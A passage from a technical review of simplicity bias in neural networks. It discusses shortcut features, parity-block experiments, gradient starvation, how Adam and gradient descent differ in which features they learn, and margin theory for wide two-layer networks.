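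The training accuracy is more surprising, because a threshold at zero misclassifies about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, yet the networks classified most of these correctly. They must have memorised them, since learning a slab would also have raised test accuracy. The noisy examples therefore led the networks to learn more than the linear coordinate, but not in a way that generalised.

Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevented the networks from memorising, but they still did not use the slabs. Training accuracy stayed at 95% even after 10 million updates. However, a strong penalty may also make the slabs harder to learn, so the networks might still use them under another form of regularisation.

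Combining networks did not help when they all relied on the same feature. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which can correct their errors if they differ. Shah and colleagues tested this on training sets small enough for single networks to overfit. On MS-5, where all coordinates are equally simple, different networks relied on different slabs. Each was about 75% accurate, and ensembles of five and ten improved on this by about 15% and 20%. On a version of LMS-7 with p = 0.5, a network using only the linear coordinate can also reach at most 75% accuracy. Every network relied on that coordinate and made the same mistakes, so an ensemble of ten was still 75% accurate.

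Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to increase its loss, can leave a network ignoring features that would make it more robust. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, and made the gaps in the 7-slabs three times as wide. A classifier using only the 5-slabs could withstand changes of size up to 0.30, and one using all 20 coordinates could withstand changes of up to 0.62. Networks with two layers of 1,000 units became fully robust to changes of size 0.25 by combining several 5-slabs, but still ignored the 7-slabs. When the changes reached 0.30, the 5-slabs were no longer enough, and training failed with 50% accuracy. This failure is weak evidence about preference, because the networks did not find any useful classifier. The result at 0.25 is more informative, because the networks used the simpler slabs despite their narrower gaps.

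### Predictivity against availability

The networks trained on noisy LMS-7 relied on a simple coordinate even though this made them five points less accurate than they could have been. Hermann and colleagues examined this kind of trade-off by varying predictivity and availability independently. Their standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and used a squared-error loss. They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9, varied the shortcut's predictivity and its amplification relative to the core feature, and averaged the results over ten runs.

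When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could favour the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the other feature. Shortcut bias, the measure used in these experiments, counts only reliance on the shortcut beyond the optimal classifier's.

For example, with a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 and the covariance of 0.6 used in the main experiments, the optimal classifier follows the shortcut in only about 16% of conflicts on the test grid, for a reliance score of −0.67. Hermann and colleagues show one network with a shortcut bias of 0.53. With these predictivities, a network with that bias would score −0.14 and follow the shortcut in about 43% of conflicts. It would rely on the shortcut far more than is optimal but still follow the core feature slightly more often than the shortcut. A positive shortcut bias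 can therefore mean partial reliance, unlike the total reliance in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

To study depth, Hermann and colleagues used a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias on the same data. To study nonlinearity, the researchers used equally predictive features with an amplification ratio of 32. Networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than networks of the same shape with linear units, and a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

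Amplification makes a feature available by making it large, so these results alone do not show that networks favour simple features. The nesting experiment tests this more directly, because both features had the same initial amplification but the core feature was nested more deeply. Networks favoured the less deeply nested feature, which the amplification setting cannot explain. The results were averaged over only three runs.

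Hermann and colleagues also analyze, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, how sensitive the output is to a small rescaling of each feature. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class mean. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once its amplification is more than 1.24 times the core feature's. The theory predicts only which sensitivity is greater, since the two first differ in the ninth derivative.

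The theory predicts no difference for linear networks, but this follows from one of its approximations. The theory treats the spread within each class as very small, so each class is nearly a single point, and the two points lie opposite each other. Any linear rule that separates them then gives the same outputs after normalisation, whatever weight it puts on each feature. The experiments with linear units are better evidence that nonlinearity increases shortcut bias.

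### How the amount of data changes the choice

A network's preference can also change with the size of its training set. The compression theory of Marty and colleagues predicts when this should happen, but testing it requires quantifying each feature's complexity.

They calculate a feature's complexity from a learning curve. To measure one feature, they shuffle all the others, so that a network can learn only from that one. They train new networks on larger and larger training sets and use each to predict the next batch of labels. The feature's complexity is the total loss on these predictions minus the loss a fully trained network would incur. For instance, if networks guess the first 500 labels, at one bit each, and predict every later label with certainty, the complexity is 500 bits. A feature is simple in this sense if a network can learn it from few examples.

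They then trained networks on digit images that contained several features at once, and measured reliance on a feature by how much accuracy dropped when they shuffled it. In one set of experiments, colour was a simple but unreliable cue, and the digit's shape was more complex but more predictive. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In the other set, a watermark predicted the label better than shape but was harder to learn. Networks relied on shape at intermediate training-set sizes and on the watermark at larger ones.

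In theory, the training-set size at which a network switches features depends on how noisy and complex the features are. Networks switched to shape with less training data when the colour was noisier, and to the watermark with less data when the shape was less predictive. According to the theory and the paper's main text, larger watermark banks should delay the switch, but a figure caption states the opposite. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

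These experiments are strong evidence that single-feature learning curves predict what happens when features compete, but they do not explain why one feature is easier to learn than another. The theory predicts a sudden switch between features because it compares classifiers that each use separate features, whereas real networks changed gradually and used both features near the switching point. Colour and watermark both depend on which simulated environment an image comes from, so they can be dependent given the label, and the data may not satisfy the IFM.

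Under the theory, another possible explanation for the noisy LMS-7 result is that the slabs' complexity may exceed the 4,000 bits they save over 40,000 examples. Shah and colleagues report that 40,000 examples are enough to learn the slabs alone, so their complexity could be well above 4,000 bits. On their dataset with 20 coordinates and wider gaps, 6,000 examples were enough. These figures do not settle whether the networks on noisy LMS-7 were below the switching point. With 400,000 examples, the slabs would save 40,000 bits, so if networks still relied on the linear coordinate, the result would be much harder to reconcile with the theory.

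### Parity blocks and two architectures

More data does not help every network learn a complex feature within the same training time. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared a small transformer with a fully connected network (multilayer perceptron, or MLP) on data made of parity blocks. Each block has d bits, and the label is the parity of a hidden half of them. A noisy block indicates the wrong label in a fixed share of examples. In most datasets, Paren draws the blocks independently given the label, so the data satisfy the IFM if we treat each block as one coordinate.

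The number of bits in a block controls the feature's availability. A 2-bit block has one relevant bit and one noise bit, so the feature is a linear coordinate. A 4-bit block contains an XOR. The relevant half can be chosen in 12,870 ways in a 16-bit block and 705,432 ways in a 22-bit block.

Paren first trained both networks on single blocks without noise, for 10,000 steps of 256 examples each. With 8,000 training examples, the MLP reliably learned blocks of up to 16 bits, and with 80,000 it learned blocks of up to 22 bits. The transformer also reached 16 bits with 8,000 examples but did worse with more. When every example was new, it failed on blocks larger than 10 bits.

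The transformer made fewer passes over each example when the training set was larger, so Paren also increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, keeping the average at 320 passes. The table gives the transformer's training accuracy, then its test accuracy.

| Training examples | 18 bits, 10,000 steps | 18 bits, scaled steps | 22 bits, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3%, 53.7% | 81.7%, 49.4% | 83.1%, 49.5% |
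| 8,000 | 88.9%, 75.7% | 86.7%, 70.5% | 82.2%, 50.6% |
| 24,000 | 59.4%, 54.9% | 79.2%, 61.0% | 90.4%, 59.7% |
| 80,000 | 50.6%, 50.1% | 100%, 100% | 87.6%, 60.0% |
| 240,000 | not reported | 100%, 100% | 77.1%, 70.2% |

With 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised 2,400 examples without learning the parity, and it could not fit even the training labels of 80,000 examples. When the number of steps increased in proportion to the training set, it learned the 18-bit block perfectly from larger sets. Larger sets still slowed training on the 22-bit block, where training accuracy was 13 points lower with 240,000 examples than with 24,000, despite ten times as many steps.

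The two 18-bit entries for 8,000 examples have the same conditions, since scaling also gives 10,000 steps at that size, but their test accuracies differ by five points. This gives an idea of the noise in these figures. The collapse with more data at 10,000 steps is much larger. Paren describes it as an effect on training speed and does not claim that more data lowers the accuracy a transformer can eventually reach.

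The architectures also responded differently to noise. Paren varied predictivity from 0.6 to 1.0 and tested the networks on blocks without noise. As predictivity fell, the MLP often memorised the training examples instead of learning the parity, while the transformer was more likely to learn it. As the blocks grew larger, the transformer's accuracy fell faster than the MLP's. A preference for simple functions could explain both results, since it would discourage memorising examples and learning large parities.

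But the networks differed in more than architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters. It also used dropout and weight decay, which the MLP did not. Both discourage memorisation, so they may explain some of the transformer's resistance to noise. Size is less likely to explain its trouble with large blocks, because in runs where every example was new, an MLP with about 2,000 parameters reliably learned blocks of up to 18 bits, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with 8 bits. The learning rates differed too, but the transformer's results still rose and then fell with more data when it used the MLP's rate. Paren presents this as a comparison between two particular families of small networks, trained with Adam or a close variant.

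### Competition between parity blocks

Datasets with several blocks show which features a network uses when it has a choice, whereas single blocks show only what it can learn. Paren paired an 8-bit block of predictivity 0.85 with a second block of 6 to 12 bits, whose predictivity ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. Whenever the more predictive block indicates the wrong label, the other does too, so the data are not an IFM and the best rule uses only the more predictive block.

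With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive block in every case, even when it was larger. For example, they used a 12-bit block that determined the label rather than a simpler block that was right 85% of the time. This is the reverse of the result in noisy LMS-7. The MLP trained for 10,000 steps at every data size, while the transformer trained for more steps as the data grew.

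A harder test, which does satisfy the IFM, combined one strong block with five weak ones. The strong block had 2 to 14 bits and determined the label. Each weak block had 2, 4 or 6 bits and a predictivity of 0.6. A classifier that uses only the weak blocks can be right 68% of the time by taking a majority vote.

After 100,000 steps on 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the strong block once it had 10 bits or more. When the weak blocks had 2 bits, both failed only at 14 bits. With a new example at every step, the MLP improved throughout, while the transformer often did worse.

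The 4-bit and 6-bit weak blocks may have made the relevant bits harder to find by adding more irrelevant inputs. In the two-block data, however, Paren found that the size of a pure-noise block, one with predictivity 0.5, usually had little effect, except when data were limited. Another possibility is that the weak blocks drew the networks away from the strong one. The 2-bit blocks should then have done this most effectively, because they are linear, but the networks learned larger strong blocks alongside them. Setting all five weak blocks to predictivity 0.5 without changing their sizes would distinguish between the two explanations.

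### Using features in stages

A network may also use a simple feature for one part of a decision and a complex feature for the rest. Du (2023) created this situation in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*. Each training image combined one of two handwritten digits with a photograph of an automobile, truck, cat or dog, and the photograph alone determined the label. The digit 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats, and the other digit only with trucks and dogs, so the digit narrowed the four possible labels to two.

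The test images combined each digit with all four kinds of photograph. The network labelled 99.73% of the images with the digit 1 as automobile or cat, including those that showed trucks or dogs. It labelled 99% of the dogs in this group as cats. The network had evidently used the digit to choose a pair of labels and the photograph to choose within the pair. Half of the test combinations had the wrong digit for their photograph, so a classifier that works this way can be at most 50% accurate, and the network's accuracy was 49.24%.

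Du measured how consistently a network used the more complex feature of each pair, on a scale where 0% means no better than guessing and 100% means always the same answer for the same kind of image. The score was 93.65% for photographs paired with digits. It was 78.05% in a dataset where a white patch in one corner narrowed the possible labels and a digit determined which one was correct. When the simpler feature alone determined the label, the scores fell to 0.93% and 0%, so the networks ignored the more complex feature, as they did in LMS-5.

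These networks learned the complex feature when the simple one didn't fully determine the label. But they followed the simple feature for the part of the label that either feature could determine. Du chose datasets that make such stages easy to see, and notes that the stages may be harder to observe in practice.

Paren tested a longer sequence with five parity blocks of increasing size and predictivity. Only the largest block predicted the label correctly on 10% of the examples, only the two largest did on another 10%, and so on. No network came close to 100% test accuracy. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached about 78%, well above the best MLP, and with larger training sets the MLPs did better. Learning several useful features in turn is evidently harder than it appeared on the two-stage datasets.

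### Comparing the studies

The five studies use different meanings of "simple", and some of them also make the simple feature larger.

| Study | What makes a feature simple | Scale of the simple feature | How networks used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | few straight pieces in its best boundary | larger spread in LMS-5, almost equal in MS-(5,7) | almost always exclusively |
| Hermann and colleagues | more amplification or less nesting | larger by design, except in the nesting experiment | more than the optimal classifier did |
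| Marty and colleagues | networks learn it from few examples | not varied separately | less as training data grew |
| Paren | few bits in its block | smaller, as fewer inputs carry it | depending on data, noise and architecture |
| Du | chosen by type: patch, then digit, then photograph | not varied separately | for the part of the label it predicted |

A feature can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. A linear coordinate multiplied by 0.01 still needs only one threshold, but a network may take longer to learn it. We can describe a large parity block in a few words, but a network may need tens of thousands of examples to find the relevant bits. The result for MS-(5,7) shows that scale alone cannot explain the preferences. But we cannot use Hermann and colleagues' amplification results as further evidence for a preference based on the number of straight pieces.

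Networks vary in how heavily they rely on a simple feature, and much of this variation can be explained by how much information about the label the feature leaves out. In LMS-5 the simple feature fully determines the label, and the networks learned only that feature. In Du's data the digit gives one of the two bits needed to identify the label, and the networks learned to get the other bit from the photograph. In Paren's two-block data, a block that predicts the label correctly 85% of the time leaves out 0.61 bits per example, and with enough data the networks learned a larger block that supplied the missing information.

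Noisy LMS-7 lies between these cases. The linear coordinate leaves out only 0.1 bits per example, and the networks memorised most of the examples that a threshold at zero gets wrong. In the ensemble experiment, the linear coordinate left out 0.5 bits and the networks still ignored the slabs, but Shah and colleagues had deliberately kept that training set small. We could separate the effects of missing information and limited data by raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 at several training-set sizes, checking each time that a network can learn the slabs alone. If the networks still used only the linear coordinate with p = 0.5 and 400,000 examples, these two effects would not be enough to explain the choice.

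## Why the linear coordinate is learned first, and how the optimiser matters

A network's bias towards the linear coordinate can arise in the first few steps of gradient descent. This is easiest to work through on the LSN data, where x₁ equals y, x₂ is a 3-slab with values −1, 0 and +1, and the other d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise.

### The pull on one neuron

A hidden unit, or neuron, with input weights w and output weight v is active on an input if w·x is positive. Suppose the network trains on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). Every example then counts equally until its logit reaches 1 on the correct side, after which it stops counting. While all the examples still count, a gradient step of size η changes the neuron's weights by

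Δw = η · v · (share of inputs that activate the neuron) · (mean of y·x over those inputs).

The product of the last two factors has one entry per coordinate, which we call the pull on that coordinate. For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is 1 in every example. A neuron with random weights is active on about half the inputs, so the pull is 0.5 for any d.

For the slab coordinate, the positive examples form two groups, each a quarter of the data. Their effects cancel, as they do for a linear learner, unless the neuron starts tilted towards one side of the slab.

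With d = 100, this tilt is small. If all the initial weights have standard deviation τ, the vector of 98 noise weights has a length of about 9.9τ. A neuron with a typical slab weight of +τ is active on 54% of the examples with x₂ = +1 and 46% of those with x₂ = −1. The pull on the slab is therefore ¼ · (0.54 − 0.46) = 0.02, which is 1/25 of the pull on the linear coordinate. In general, the slab's pull is about 0.2/√d.

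The imbalance grows as the linear weight increases. The table shows the pulls for the same neuron at different ratios of its linear weight to the length of its noise weights.

| Linear weight ÷ length of noise weights | Pull on linear coordinate | Pull on slab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |

A neuron with a positive output weight soon has a large positive linear weight, so it is active on nearly all positive examples, whose slab values cancel. A neuron with a negative output weight ends up active only on negative examples, where the slab is 0. Both kinds of neuron are still active on half of the data, so the linear pull doesn't change.

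These figures assume a large batch. With n examples, the sampling error in the slab's pull is about 0.5/√n, or 0.005 for 10,000 examples and 0.05 for 100. The errors in the 98 noise coordinates have a combined length of about 0.07 for 10,000 examples and 0.7 for 100. In a batch of 100, the combined pull of the noise coordinates is therefore stronger than that of the linear coordinate.

### A theorem for one slab

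Shah and colleagues turn this calculation into a theorem about a network with k hidden ReLU units and no constant terms. They make the following assumptions:

- The output weights stay fixed at ±1/√k, and only the input weights train.
- The initial input weights are small, with a standard deviation of 1/(√(dk) · log² d).
- The number of examples is at least of order d², and d is large compared with √k · log k.
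- Training uses the hinge loss and a constant number of large-batch steps, each on new examples.

With high probability, the test error is then at most one over a polynomial in d. Each neuron's linear weight has size close to 2/√k, while its slab weight is at most of order 1/(√(dk) · log d). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the linear weight is therefore about √d times as large as the slab weight, which has barely moved from its starting value.

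The theorem applies only to very large d, so it doesn't cover the experiments. The proof requires log d to be at least (8c/η)², where c is more than 14 and the step size η must be below 4 for training to take even one step. So d must have more than 300 digits. The gradient formulas hold at d = 100, but the evidence for exclusive reliance in realistic networks comes from experiments.

The theorem also covers only one slab. If the other 99 coordinates were all 3-slabs, the pull on each would still be about 0.02, but their combined length would be about 0.2 at any d. These pulls would be less coordinated than the linear pull, because each neuron's slab pulls follow its own chance tilts, while the linear pull is positive for every neuron.

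A large d can't be the whole explanation either. With only the linear and slab coordinates and no noise, half of the neurons are active on just one of the two slab values. The slab's pull on these neurons has size 0.25, and the linear pull is 0.25 or 0.75. Yet Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the linear coordinate even when the data had just one linear coordinate and one 7-slab.

### Which neurons grow fastest

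Differences in growth rate can explain a preference even in two dimensions. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, study networks that train both layers on cross-entropy from very small weights. At first all logits are near zero, so every example pulls with strength ½ and the neurons do not affect one another. What happens to a neuron depends only on its direction v, a vector of length 1, through the function

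G(v) = average of ½ · y · ReLU(v·x).

A neuron that points in direction v, with an output weight of the same sign as G(v), grows exponentially at the rate |G(v)|. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that if the initial weights are small enough, only neurons near the directions with the largest |G| become large. The rest stay negligible until the large ones reach a constant size. The number of these directions depends on the data and not on the width of the network. The proof assumes infinitesimal training steps, a slightly smoothed ReLU and some technical conditions on the data.

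We can apply this criterion to the linear and slab coordinates of LSN. For a neuron that points along the linear axis in either direction, |G| is 0.25. For one that points towards the positive examples at (1, 1), it is √2/8, or about 0.18. When the first neuron has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown only about 130-fold. A neuron's contribution to the output is proportional to the product of its input and output weights, so if both started at the same size, the second neuron's contribution is then about 57 times smaller than the first's. Smaller initial weights leave more time for this gap to widen.

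The result depends on the scale of the slab. If its positive values were −2 and +2, a neuron pointing towards (1, 2) would grow at a rate of √5/8, or 0.28, and would overtake the linear ones. The switch occurs when the slab's values are √3 times as large as those of the linear coordinate. A coordinate that needs only one threshold is therefore not guaranteed to be learned first.

The theorem can apply to data that a straight line can't separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov's main example has an XOR pattern, with positive examples clustered around two opposite points on one axis and negative examples around two opposite points on another. Here |G| has four winning directions, one for each cluster. With 20 neurons, the chance that at least one direction is missed is about 1%. In an experiment with 4,096 neurons, almost all ended up in these four directions, and the same happened when the angle between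 the axes was 60 degrees instead of 90.

The XOR network is simple in that it uses few directions, although its decision boundary is not linear. Tsoy and Konstantinov also extend the result to unlimited training on XOR data, under an assumption about a four-neuron network that they checked numerically. The next section discusses the limit of long training on IFM data, which is a separate question.

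### Gradient starvation

Early growth explains why the linear coordinate gets ahead, but not why the others don't catch up. One explanation is gradient starvation, in which fitting one feature removes the gradient needed to learn another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the idea for cross-entropy loss.

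Under cross-entropy, an example that the network already classifies confidently barely changes the weights. Once the linear coordinate alone makes the network confident about every example, hardly any gradient is left for learning the slab, even though the slab may be just as predictive as before. Under the hinge loss, the gradient is zero once every logit has passed 1 on the correct side.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two crescent-shaped classes in the plane and a network of 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly so that a line could separate the classes with a margin of 0.1, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and switching the optimiser to Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

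Their formal result concerns the lazy regime with a small weight penalty. They define features as the principal directions of a matrix built from the network's gradients, so a feature need not be an input coordinate. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength are slightly mixed across the examples. The reduced response can still be well above zero, so the theorem supports the claim that the network underuses the weaker feature, but not that it ignores it completely.

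Starvation may also explain the memorisation in noisy LMS-7. The linear coordinate determines the labels of about 36,000 of the 40,000 training examples, and these soon stop contributing much gradient. The other 4,000 lie in the interval where the coordinate is uninformative. A network that can learn the slabs from 40,000 examples may be unable to learn them from 4,000, and may memorise the labels of those 4,000 instead.

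As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which penalises large logits instead of large weights. The logits then settle at a moderate size, where the examples still contribute to the gradient. On the crescent data, this gave a curved boundary with a larger margin. On LSN, however, a multiple of x₁ can give every example exactly the ideal logit, so the penalty alone does not push the classifier to use the slab.

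### Gradient descent on Gaussian data

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses an IFM dataset on which gradient descent and Adam lead to different rules. The first coordinate is linear, the second is a Gaussian 3-slab, and any others are noise. In the version where the first two coordinates have the same standard deviation σ, their means are as follows.

| Label | Mean of x₁ | Mean of x₂ |
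|---|---|---|
| +1 | μ(ω − 1/ω)/2 | −μ or +μ, with equal probability |
| −1 | −μ(ω + 1/ω)/2 | 0 |

The number ω is the distance between the class means on the linear coordinate, divided by μ. Adding the two log-likelihood ratios gives the naive Bayes rule

f*(x) = (ωμ/σ²) · x₁ + ln cosh(μx₂/σ²).

The optimal boundary is therefore a V with a rounded tip. Far from the tip, its two arms follow x₁ = −|x₂|/ω, apart from a small constant shift. Vasudeva and colleagues chose the means so that the tip is at the origin, because their network has no constant terms and its boundary always passes through that point.

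They prove that gradient descent ends with the rule "predict +1 if x₁ is positive". The proof assumes infinitely many examples, infinitesimal steps, fixed output weights, clusters that are far enough apart, and inputs with only the two informative coordinates. They show that every neuron keeps turning towards the linear axis, in the positive direction if its output weight is positive and in the negative direction otherwise.

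The loss in this proof is −y·f(x), whose gradient with respect to the network's output has the same size for every example, however confident the network is. Gradient starvation therefore cannot occur, yet gradient descent still learns a linear rule. Starvation may strengthen the preference for the linear coordinate in ordinary training, but the preference can arise without it.

### Why sign updates use both coordinates

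Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Without the averaging, this ratio is just the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount. In the example with d = 100, the pulls of 0.50 and 0.02 would produce equally large steps.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, with such sign updates on the Gaussian data, each neuron ends up pointing in one of three directions, provided the initial weights are small and μ/σ is within a limited range. A neuron with a positive output weight moves equally far along both coordinates, so it ends up pointing along (1, 1) if its slab weight began positive and along (1, −1) if it began negative. For a neuron with a negative output weight, the slab weight oscillates around zero, so the neuron ends up pointing along (−1, 0).

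With many neurons, the output is proportional to

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2 · ReLU(−x₁).

The boundary is x₁ = −|x₂|/3, so the network uses both coordinates. But its arms have slope 1/3 for every ω, while those of the optimal boundary have slope 1/ω, so when ω is 10, for example, the network gives the slab too much weight. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the bent boundary has a lower error than the linear one when ω is moderate and the clusters are far enough apart.

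The analysis also covers Adam with long running averages, on a version of the data without noise. Adam's boundary is again closer to the optimum than gradient descent's, but the difference is smaller than in the Gaussian data. One reason is that gradient descent itself learns a partly nonlinear rule when each cluster is a single point.

### The size of the gain

Experiments with cross-entropy loss and 5,000 examples gave the same kinds of boundary. With μ = 0.3, ω = 2 and standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.15 for the two coordinates, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 points higher than gradient descent's. We can compare this with the accuracies of three fixed rules on the same distribution.

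| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| x₁ > 0 | 99.39% |
| x₁ > −0.075 | 99.62% |
| Naive Bayes | 99.72% |

The reported gain is almost all of the 0.33-point difference between the first rule and naive Bayes. However, moving the threshold on x₁ recovers about two thirds of this difference without using the slab. The network of Vasudeva and colleagues cannot shift the threshold this way because it has no constant terms. The boundary plots are therefore better evidence that Adam uses the second coordinate than the accuracy gain is.

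The gain was 0.595 points with μ = 0.25, but only 0.203 points when the data had 20 coordinates and the network had half as many neurons. Extra noise coordinates may partly explain this, because a sign update also gives every noise weight a full-sized step. The update can't distinguish a weak signal from a sampling error of the same size. In the d = 100 example, the slab's pull on a neuron with a typical tilt would have the correct sign in only about 66% of batches of 100 examples.

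### The Boolean features task

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested a harder nonlinear feature, using data with 50 coordinates, each −1 or +1. Eight of these, the core bits, determine the label through a staircase function, which is +1 if x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₈ is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Another bit is a simple spurious feature with a correlation strength of 0.9, and the remaining 41 are noise. If the spurious bit is independent of the core bits given the label, the data fit the IFM with the eight core bits as one block.

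They trained a three-layer network with each optimiser and compared the networks at similar training losses. To find out what the hidden layers had learned, they retrained only the last layer to predict the core function and measured how well its predictions correlated with that function. They did the same for the spurious feature.

| Optimiser | Test accuracy | Core correlation | Spurious correlation |
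|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 89.6% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Adam | 97.9% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Here the advantage is much larger than on the Gaussian data. But the core function is easier to start learning than a symmetric slab, because its first bit has a linear relation to the label. Over all combinations of the eight bits, the average of y times the first bit is 0.27, compared with a corresponding average of zero for a symmetric slab. So the result shows that Adam helped the network learn a complex feature, but not that it would help when the feature has no linear signal.

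### Rotating the data

Sign updates treat each column of the input separately, so their advantage could depend on having one feature per column. The earlier argument that rotation makes no difference to gradient descent doesn't apply to sign updates. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that Adam and sign updates are invariant to reordering the axes, but not to rotations in general.

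DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, tested this on Vasudeva and colleagues' data. With the original axes, Adam and sign updates gave the bent boundary. After a rotation of only 5.6 degrees, both gave a straight line that was worse than the one from gradient descent. The result was similar when the network had constant terms and trained its output weights.

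The pulls in the d = 100 example suggest why. Rotating the linear and slab coordinates by an angle γ adds 0.5 · sin γ to the pull on the second column, which exceeds the slab's pull of 0.02 once γ is more than about 2.3 degrees. The linear coordinate then determines the sign of the pull in both columns, and a neuron's initial tilt towards the slab no longer matters.

DePavia and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, sign updates on rotated data always lead to the rule "predict +1 if x₁ + x₂ is positive", where x₁ and x₂ are the rotated columns. The rule's boundary stays at 45 degrees to the axes whatever the rotation, while the boundary from gradient descent turns with the data. With their experiment's parameters and a rotation of 5.6 degrees, we calculate that the sign-update rule is correct 97.0% of the time and the gradient-descent rule 99.7%.

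The smaller the rotation, the stronger the linear signal must be for the theorem's proof to apply. At 5.6 degrees, ω must be more than 20, although the experiment found the same effect with ω = 4.8. So the theorem does not show that an arbitrarily small rotation removes the advantage on any given dataset. These results come from two-dimensional data and the loss −y·f(x), so they don't show what happens with cross-entropy and many slabs.

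The nonlinear boundary can return if Adam is run along better axes. DePavia and colleagues sampled gradients at random weights, found their principal directions, and used these as the axes for Adam. The boundary was then nonlinear and rotated with the data. This also required a large value, 3.0, for the constant that Adam adds to the gradient's size before dividing by it. Without the new axes, the same constant made the boundary almost linear even on unrotated data.

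Other work shows that rotation affects Adam but does not show that it changes which features a network uses. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), random rotations of the weight space made Adam's training less effective, especially when they mixed more of the weights. In a matrix-recovery experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but did not make recovery systematically better or worse.

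The slab experiments of Shah and colleagues are consistent with Adam losing its advantage when the data is rotated. They rotated their data at random by default, and their networks still did not use the slabs when they replaced SGD with Adam or RMSProp, a related method. But no one seems to have directly compared Adam on rotated and unrotated versions of these 50-coordinate datasets.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between studies. Paren's networks, which learned complex parity blocks even though a simpler alternative was available, trained with Adam or a close variant on data with one bit per column, while the networks on noisy LMS-7 trained with SGD. Training both kinds of network with both optimisers, on the original and the rotated data, would show how much of the difference comes from the optimiser and its axes.

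## Why a fully trained network can depend on one coordinate

The first steps of training can favor the linear coordinate, but they do not determine the final network. With cross-entropy loss on separable data, the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every example correctly, because larger weights make every output larger and lower the loss further. Only the proportions between the weights can converge. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, a theorem identifies the final proportions, and on some IFM data they put all the input weight on the linear coordinate.

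### The normalised margin

When an example's output is large and has the correct sign, its loss is almost exactly exp(−y·f(x)). The examples with the smallest y·f(x) therefore contribute nearly all of the average loss. The normalised margin measures how large this smallest output is for a given size of the weights:

normalised margin = (smallest value of y·f(x) on the data) / S,

where S is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, including the constants added inside the hidden units. Doubling every weight multiplies both the output and S by four, so the ratio stays the same.

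Suppose two networks have S = 50 and normalised margins of 0.354 and 0.1. Their smallest outputs are 17.7 and 5, so their losses on those examples are about 0.00000002 and 0.007. A small advantage in normalised margin matters more as the weights grow.

A hidden unit computes a·ReLU(w·x + b). If we double a and halve w and b, the output does not change, but S does. S is smallest when |a| equals the length of the vector (w, b), and the unit then adds 2·|a|·length to S. For example, the network

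½ · ReLU(x₁ + 1) − ½ · ReLU(1 − x₁)

has outputs +1 and −1 at x₁ = +1 and −1. Both units have a vector (w, b) of length √2, so S = 2 · (½√2 + ½√2) = 2.83, and the normalised margin is 1/2.83 = 0.354.

### Where training ends if it converges

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) studies networks with infinitely many hidden units. It shows that if training in the rich regime converges, the limit has the largest normalised margin that any network with one hidden layer can reach. This is a strong result because the training problem is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a worse solution.

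Chizat and Bach's proof assumes infinitesimal training steps, a loss with an exponential tail (such as cross-entropy), and initial neurons that cover every direction. If all the neurons started in the same direction, they would stay together, and the network would usually not reach the largest margin. The main version of the theorem requires a smoother activation function than ReLU. A second version covers ReLU but needs a further technical assumption, which Chizat and Bach call "arguably too strong".

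Limiting S favours networks that use few distinct kinds of neuron, which is often an advantage. In Chizat and Bach's experiments, where only two coordinates determined the class and the rest were noise, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer. Chizat and Bach also proved a bound on test error whose main term depends on the number of directions needed to separate the classes, not on the number of coordinates. But the preference for few directions does not distinguish noise from predictive coordinates that add nothing to the margin.

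### The theorem for IFM data

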